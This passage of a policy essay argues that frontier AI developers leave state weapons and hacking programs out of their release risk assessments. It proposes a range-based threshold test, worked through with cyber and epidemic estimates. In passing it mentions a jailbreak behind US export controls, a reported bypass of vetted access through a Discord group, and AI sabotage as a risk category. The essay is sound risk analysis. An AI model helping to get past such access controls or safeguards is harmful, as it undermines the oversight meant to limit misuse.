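Anthropic then concludes that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks are low for each of its priority threats. Those threats do not include state programs seeking known agents, or cyberattacks by anyone. Anthropic openly limits the report to a small number of especially important catastrophic risks, which is a reasonable way to organise research but a weaker basis for a cost-benefit conclusion, which has to include every harm large enough to affect the answer. Anthropic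 counts the benefits broadly, including all the useful things it can do by remaining a leading AI company.

Because "very low but not negligible" also isn't a number, a reader can't add the risk from a state program to it and check whether the total is still acceptable.

Anthropic recommends that, at the two highest capability levels, companies across the industry secure their models against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible system for enforcing its recommendations. No such system exists yet. A state that joined one and followed its rules would no longer count as a threat to other participants' weights. As in the nuclear precedent, an outside authority has to take on the risk before a company may ignore it.

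*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten policy by the research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic can use Risk Reports to signal that the risk from the whole industry has become unacceptable. Such a signal would be especially useful for addressing the risk from state programs, because one company's withdrawal may do little to hinder a program that can choose among several models. But Anthropic can send this signal only if it assesses those programs.

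### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework goes some way toward requiring the company to judge the risk from excluded attackers. Before deploying a model with High capabilities, it assesses the residual risk of severe harm, and a death caused by a government's weapon is as severe as any other. However, the framework's biological threshold at that level concerns novices, and its criteria don't clearly require a separate finding that other attackers add little risk. OpenAI's reviewers could therefore ask for that finding or approve the release without it.

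Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold leaves out large state programs, so the threshold alone would never prompt the company to consider them. Both companies could close this gap by adding a question to their release reviews, but they would need a defined limit on risk to compare the answer with. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they studied scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the limits relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Several companies also judged their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry while each company appears no worse than the rest.

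### The reasons for and against a release

Even if neither the law nor a developer's policy mentions state attackers, the developer still has to justify releasing the model by its effects. An attack harms its victims just as badly whether it comes from a state or a terrorist group. If the developer counts the benefits to all users, including government hospitals, it should also count the harm from all users, including government weapons laboratories.

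Weighing the risk from state attackers is a much smaller task than preventing it. The most common objection, that a company can't defeat an intelligence service, is a good reason not to promise protection against one, but a developer can still weigh the risk. It could consider state programs, conclude that they would gain little or that the benefits justify the risk, and release the model unchanged. It would then be accepting the risk knowingly, and other people could examine its reasons.

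Developers can also argue that this duty has no clear limit, since any useful technology helps some governments do harm and nobody expects a spreadsheet maker to study weapons programs. AI developers differ from spreadsheet makers in the scale of the possible harm and in their own evidence. A company that has reported significant uplift for well-resourced attackers, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, can hardly leave the study of those attackers to others.

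### The restricted releases of 2026

The two best-known cases of developers holding back a model both concern cyber capabilities. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI limited the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra in September.

Neither kind of limit depends on a finding about states. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cyber, a rating that describes what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Ben_N discusses Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of "defender-first" access, in which people who protect computer systems get a powerful model before the public does. That head start helps them against both foreign intelligence services and ransomware gangs. A developer can therefore take useful precautions against states without estimating how much risk they pose, so such a restriction does not prove that the developer made that estimate.

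The US government drew the clearest distinction by nationality when it imposed export controls on Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. But according to Ben_N's second-hand account, it acted out of concern about a jailbreak, not on evidence that a particular state program was using the models. Ben_N calls the intervention abrupt and doubts that it was a transparent licensing decision.

Both developers later chose to offer different versions to different users. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to vetted partners and the more restricted Fable 5 to other customers, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers.

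Vetting doesn't always prevent unauthorised access. Ben_N recalls reading that outsiders had gained access to Mythos through a private chat group on Discord. This is hearsay, but if hobbyists could do it, an intelligence service could too.

### What a developer can do about state uplift

The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members usually combine several kinds of safeguards. The options below can also be combined, but they are worth comparing separately because their effects on state attackers and their drawbacks differ so much.

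| Option | Effect on state uplift | Cost to defenders and other users |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model and disclose the gap | None directly | Almost none, unless the details help attackers |
| Give the full model only to vetted customers | Lower, but front companies, stolen keys and insiders remain | Defenders without approval go without |
| Block dangerous functions for everyone | Lower for ordinary accounts; rival models can replace some of the help | Scientists and security staff lose useful answers |
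| Detect and ban state users | Cuts the help short, but can't take back what they have learned | Less privacy and some wrongly closed accounts |
| Share intelligence and warn defenders | Little change in the help itself, but less harm from it | Staff time, and a risk of exposing sensitive information |
| Delay the release | Shortens the state's lead over open-weight alternatives | Everyone waits, apart from defenders with early access |
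| Refuse to release | Ends ordinary use, but not theft or use of rival models | Everyone loses the model |

Disclosing that a safety argument leaves out state attackers takes little effort, and it is too easily dismissed. Governments learn from it which attackers no company claims to be stopping. But disclosure doesn't stop attacks or reduce the risk, so it is enough on its own only if the release would have been acceptable without it.

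Detection has worked better against states than one might expect, since Anthropic found several state-linked groups after they had started using Claude, but it often came too late. By the time the company banned the Yemeni weapons developers and the builder of Mali's surveillance platform, both had software that could run without Claude. Ben_N argues that detection helps only if someone can intervene before the harm is done. Investigators have many chances to catch a bioweapons program that uses a model for years, but hardly any to catch a team that needs one good answer.

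Developers also have to pay for this work and keep doing it. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to use slower, more thorough classifiers to look for jailbreaks after conversations had ended. By February 2026, it had given this monitoring less emphasis because it hadn't found the results "actionable enough to prioritize". That may be sensible if the aim is to catch widely available jailbreaks, which the company can also find by searching the internet and paying bounty hunters. It is less reassuring for a jailbreak that only one government knows, because nobody will post it online or report it for a bounty.

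For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. This work would help even against a state that uses another company's model, without burdening ordinary users. Its value depends on whether governments act on the recommendations, which Anthropic doesn't control.

Restrictions have more drawbacks than they seem to at first. Ben_N makes the general case against them and also repeats a point by the forecaster Eli Lifland. If a company delays a public release but keeps using the model for its own research, the gap between its internal models and everyone else's grows, and outsiders get less warning. A developer that considers a model too dangerous to sell should therefore also ask whether it is too dangerous to use internally.

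Delay is most useful when defenders can use the time, so it helps more against hacking campaigns than against long weapons programs. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development even when its policy doesn't require it, but that freedom doesn't determine when it should pause.

How easily a developer can reverse its decision also matters. A company can tighten access to a hosted model after discovering a state user, but it can't recall an open-weight model. Ben_N therefore suggests stricter thresholds for releasing weights than for selling access. By the same reasoning, a developer needs better evidence about excluded attackers before releasing weights than before selling access.

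### A test for whether the exclusion matters

A developer can find out whether leaving out states affects its decision even without an exact estimate of the risk from them. It can start with the residual risk from covered attackers, C, and the most risk it would accept, T. It then estimates a plausible range, from L to H, for the risk that excluded attackers add after any safeguards that would affect them.

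- If C + H is no more than T, the release passes even on the pessimistic estimate. The developer can leave the class out of its detailed argument and disclose that it did so.
- If C + L is more than T, the release fails even on the optimistic estimate. The developer has to change the plan.
- If T lies between the two totals, the decision depends on the excluded class. The developer has to resolve the exclusion before release.

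A developer can resolve the exclusion of state attackers by finding evidence that narrows the range of risk estimates, or by changing the release until even the high estimate is acceptable. A government could also take responsibility for part of the risk, if it has the means to reduce that part. Mentioning state attackers in a footnote doesn't resolve the exclusion, because the total risk stays the same.

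A developer without a numerical threshold can still use the test by describing a low and a high case for state uplift and asking the people who approve releases whether they would make the same decision in both. If they wouldn't, the uncertainty about state uplift is the one that matters most.

### Applying the test to cyber

We can use Anterola and colleagues' estimates for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, with their reference point of $1 billion a year as T. For the low end of the range, we use their assumption that established state-level operators would succeed no more often than before. For the high end, we suppose that these operators would succeed 20% more often. Known cases of state hacking with AI suggest that zero increase is too optimistic, but none establishes how large the increase is.

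On their figures, each 10% increase in these operators' success adds $9 billion a year in harm if the public has access to the model. If only vetted customers could use it, about 6% of that extra harm would remain.

| Increase in state-level operators' success | Added harm with public access | Added harm with vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion | $0.32 billion |
| 10% | $76.9 billion | $0.86 billion |
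| 20% | $85.9 billion | $1.40 billion |

Public access fails in every row, mostly because of the risk from criminals, so a developer could reject a full public release without settling the argument about states.

Vetted access passes in the first two rows and fails in the third. It fails once operators' success rises by more than about 13%, so the developer would have to address the excluded risk before releasing the model even to vetted customers. It could test the model on the tasks that Anterola and colleagues assumed it would not help with, such as staying hidden in a network for months. Or it could improve the vetting. At 20% uplift, the plan would pass if vetting left less than 4% of the extra harm instead of 6%. That would probably mean rejecting more companies, including some honest ones that need protection.

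This example undercounts espionage and barely covers an attack on a power grid during a war. A developer worried mainly about such attacks would need a separate estimate, because an annual average can be low even when there is a small chance of a disaster.

### Applying the test to biology

In this example, C is the 1,200 expected deaths a year from lone wolves that would remain in Righetti's scenario if safeguards blocked 90% of the added risk. The developer's threshold, T, is 2,000, an invented number that lets the release pass if state attackers are left out.

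The risk the model adds through states depends on how often a state might cause an epidemic without the model and how much the model raises that rate. The low estimate assumes that states would cause one epidemic every 1,000 years and that the model makes this 1% more likely, which adds one epidemic every 100,000 years. The high estimate counts the 1977 influenza, which may have come from an accident in a state program. One such event in about 80 years, made 16% more likely, adds one epidemic every 500 years. Righetti's figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

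| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra epidemics caused by states | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 500 years |
| Expected deaths a year from states | 14 | 2,800 |
| Total with lone wolves | 1,214 | 4,000 |
| Result (T = 2,000) | Passes | Fails |

The threshold lies between the totals, so the exclusion again determines the result. One extra epidemic about every 1,750 years would be enough to change it. If a novel weapon killed 10 million people, within the range of 7 to 13 million excess deaths that Anthropic cites for COVID-19, one such event every 12,500 years would be enough. No historical record could distinguish such rates.

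Whether the release passes can depend on whether the developer measures marginal or absolute risk. Suppose that states could get 90% of the same help from rival models within a few months, a delay too short to matter much to a long program. The developer would then add at most 280 expected deaths a year from states, for a total of at most 1,480 with lone wolves included, and the release would pass. A developer should use the same comparison for both groups, so the total would be lower still if lone wolves could also use those rivals. But if every developer released a similar model on the same grounds, their combined effect could still be 4,000 expected deaths a year, twice the threshold.

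On these figures, one company's refusal would prevent only a small part of the harm from states. It would be more useful to tell governments that the industry as a whole may have exceeded an acceptable level of risk, and to support measures that apply to every developer. However, a company can rely on this reasoning only if rival models are close substitutes for its own in biology. The 90% figure is only a convenient assumption unless the company has compared the models when used by expert teams.

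### The objection that the range is guesswork

Critics of the test can fairly say that its ranges are guesses. A developer that wanted to release its model could choose a low upper estimate, and an opponent could choose one high enough to block any release. Putting a guess into a formula can also make the guess look more reliable than it is.

But a developer that leaves states out of the total is also guessing, because it is counting their risk as zero without saying so. A range of 14 to 2,800 is very imprecise, but it is more honest than zero, and others can challenge its assumptions. The decision may not require a precise estimate either. In the cyber example, public access failed at every value in the range.

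Anthropic already uses rough estimates to decide which kinds of AI sabotage to prioritise. It looks for those that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. AI sabotage has never caused such a catastrophe, so there are no accident statistics from which to calculate that figure. If rough estimates are good enough for that, they are also good enough to show whether state attackers could change a release decision.

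Developers can also make the range harder to manipulate. They should calculate how much uplift to state attackers would change the decision before asking people with no stake in the release whether that much is plausible. Weapons inspectors and intelligence analysts are better able to judge "one extra epidemic in 1,750 years" than to estimate a number from scratch. For each end of the range, developers should describe the program, the task the model would help with and the resulting harm, so that nobody can raise the upper estimate just by imagining something worse.

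A very wide range will often include the threshold. If developers had to wait for precise evidence each time, the test would block many releases with real benefits, including for defenders. The test should therefore apply to each version of a release separately. A developer that can't settle the question for a public release may be able to pass the test with fewer users, fewer functions or a shorter first period of access, and can widen access as evidence arrives. If even the narrowest useful version depends on an optimistic guess about states, the people who approve the release should know they are relying on it.
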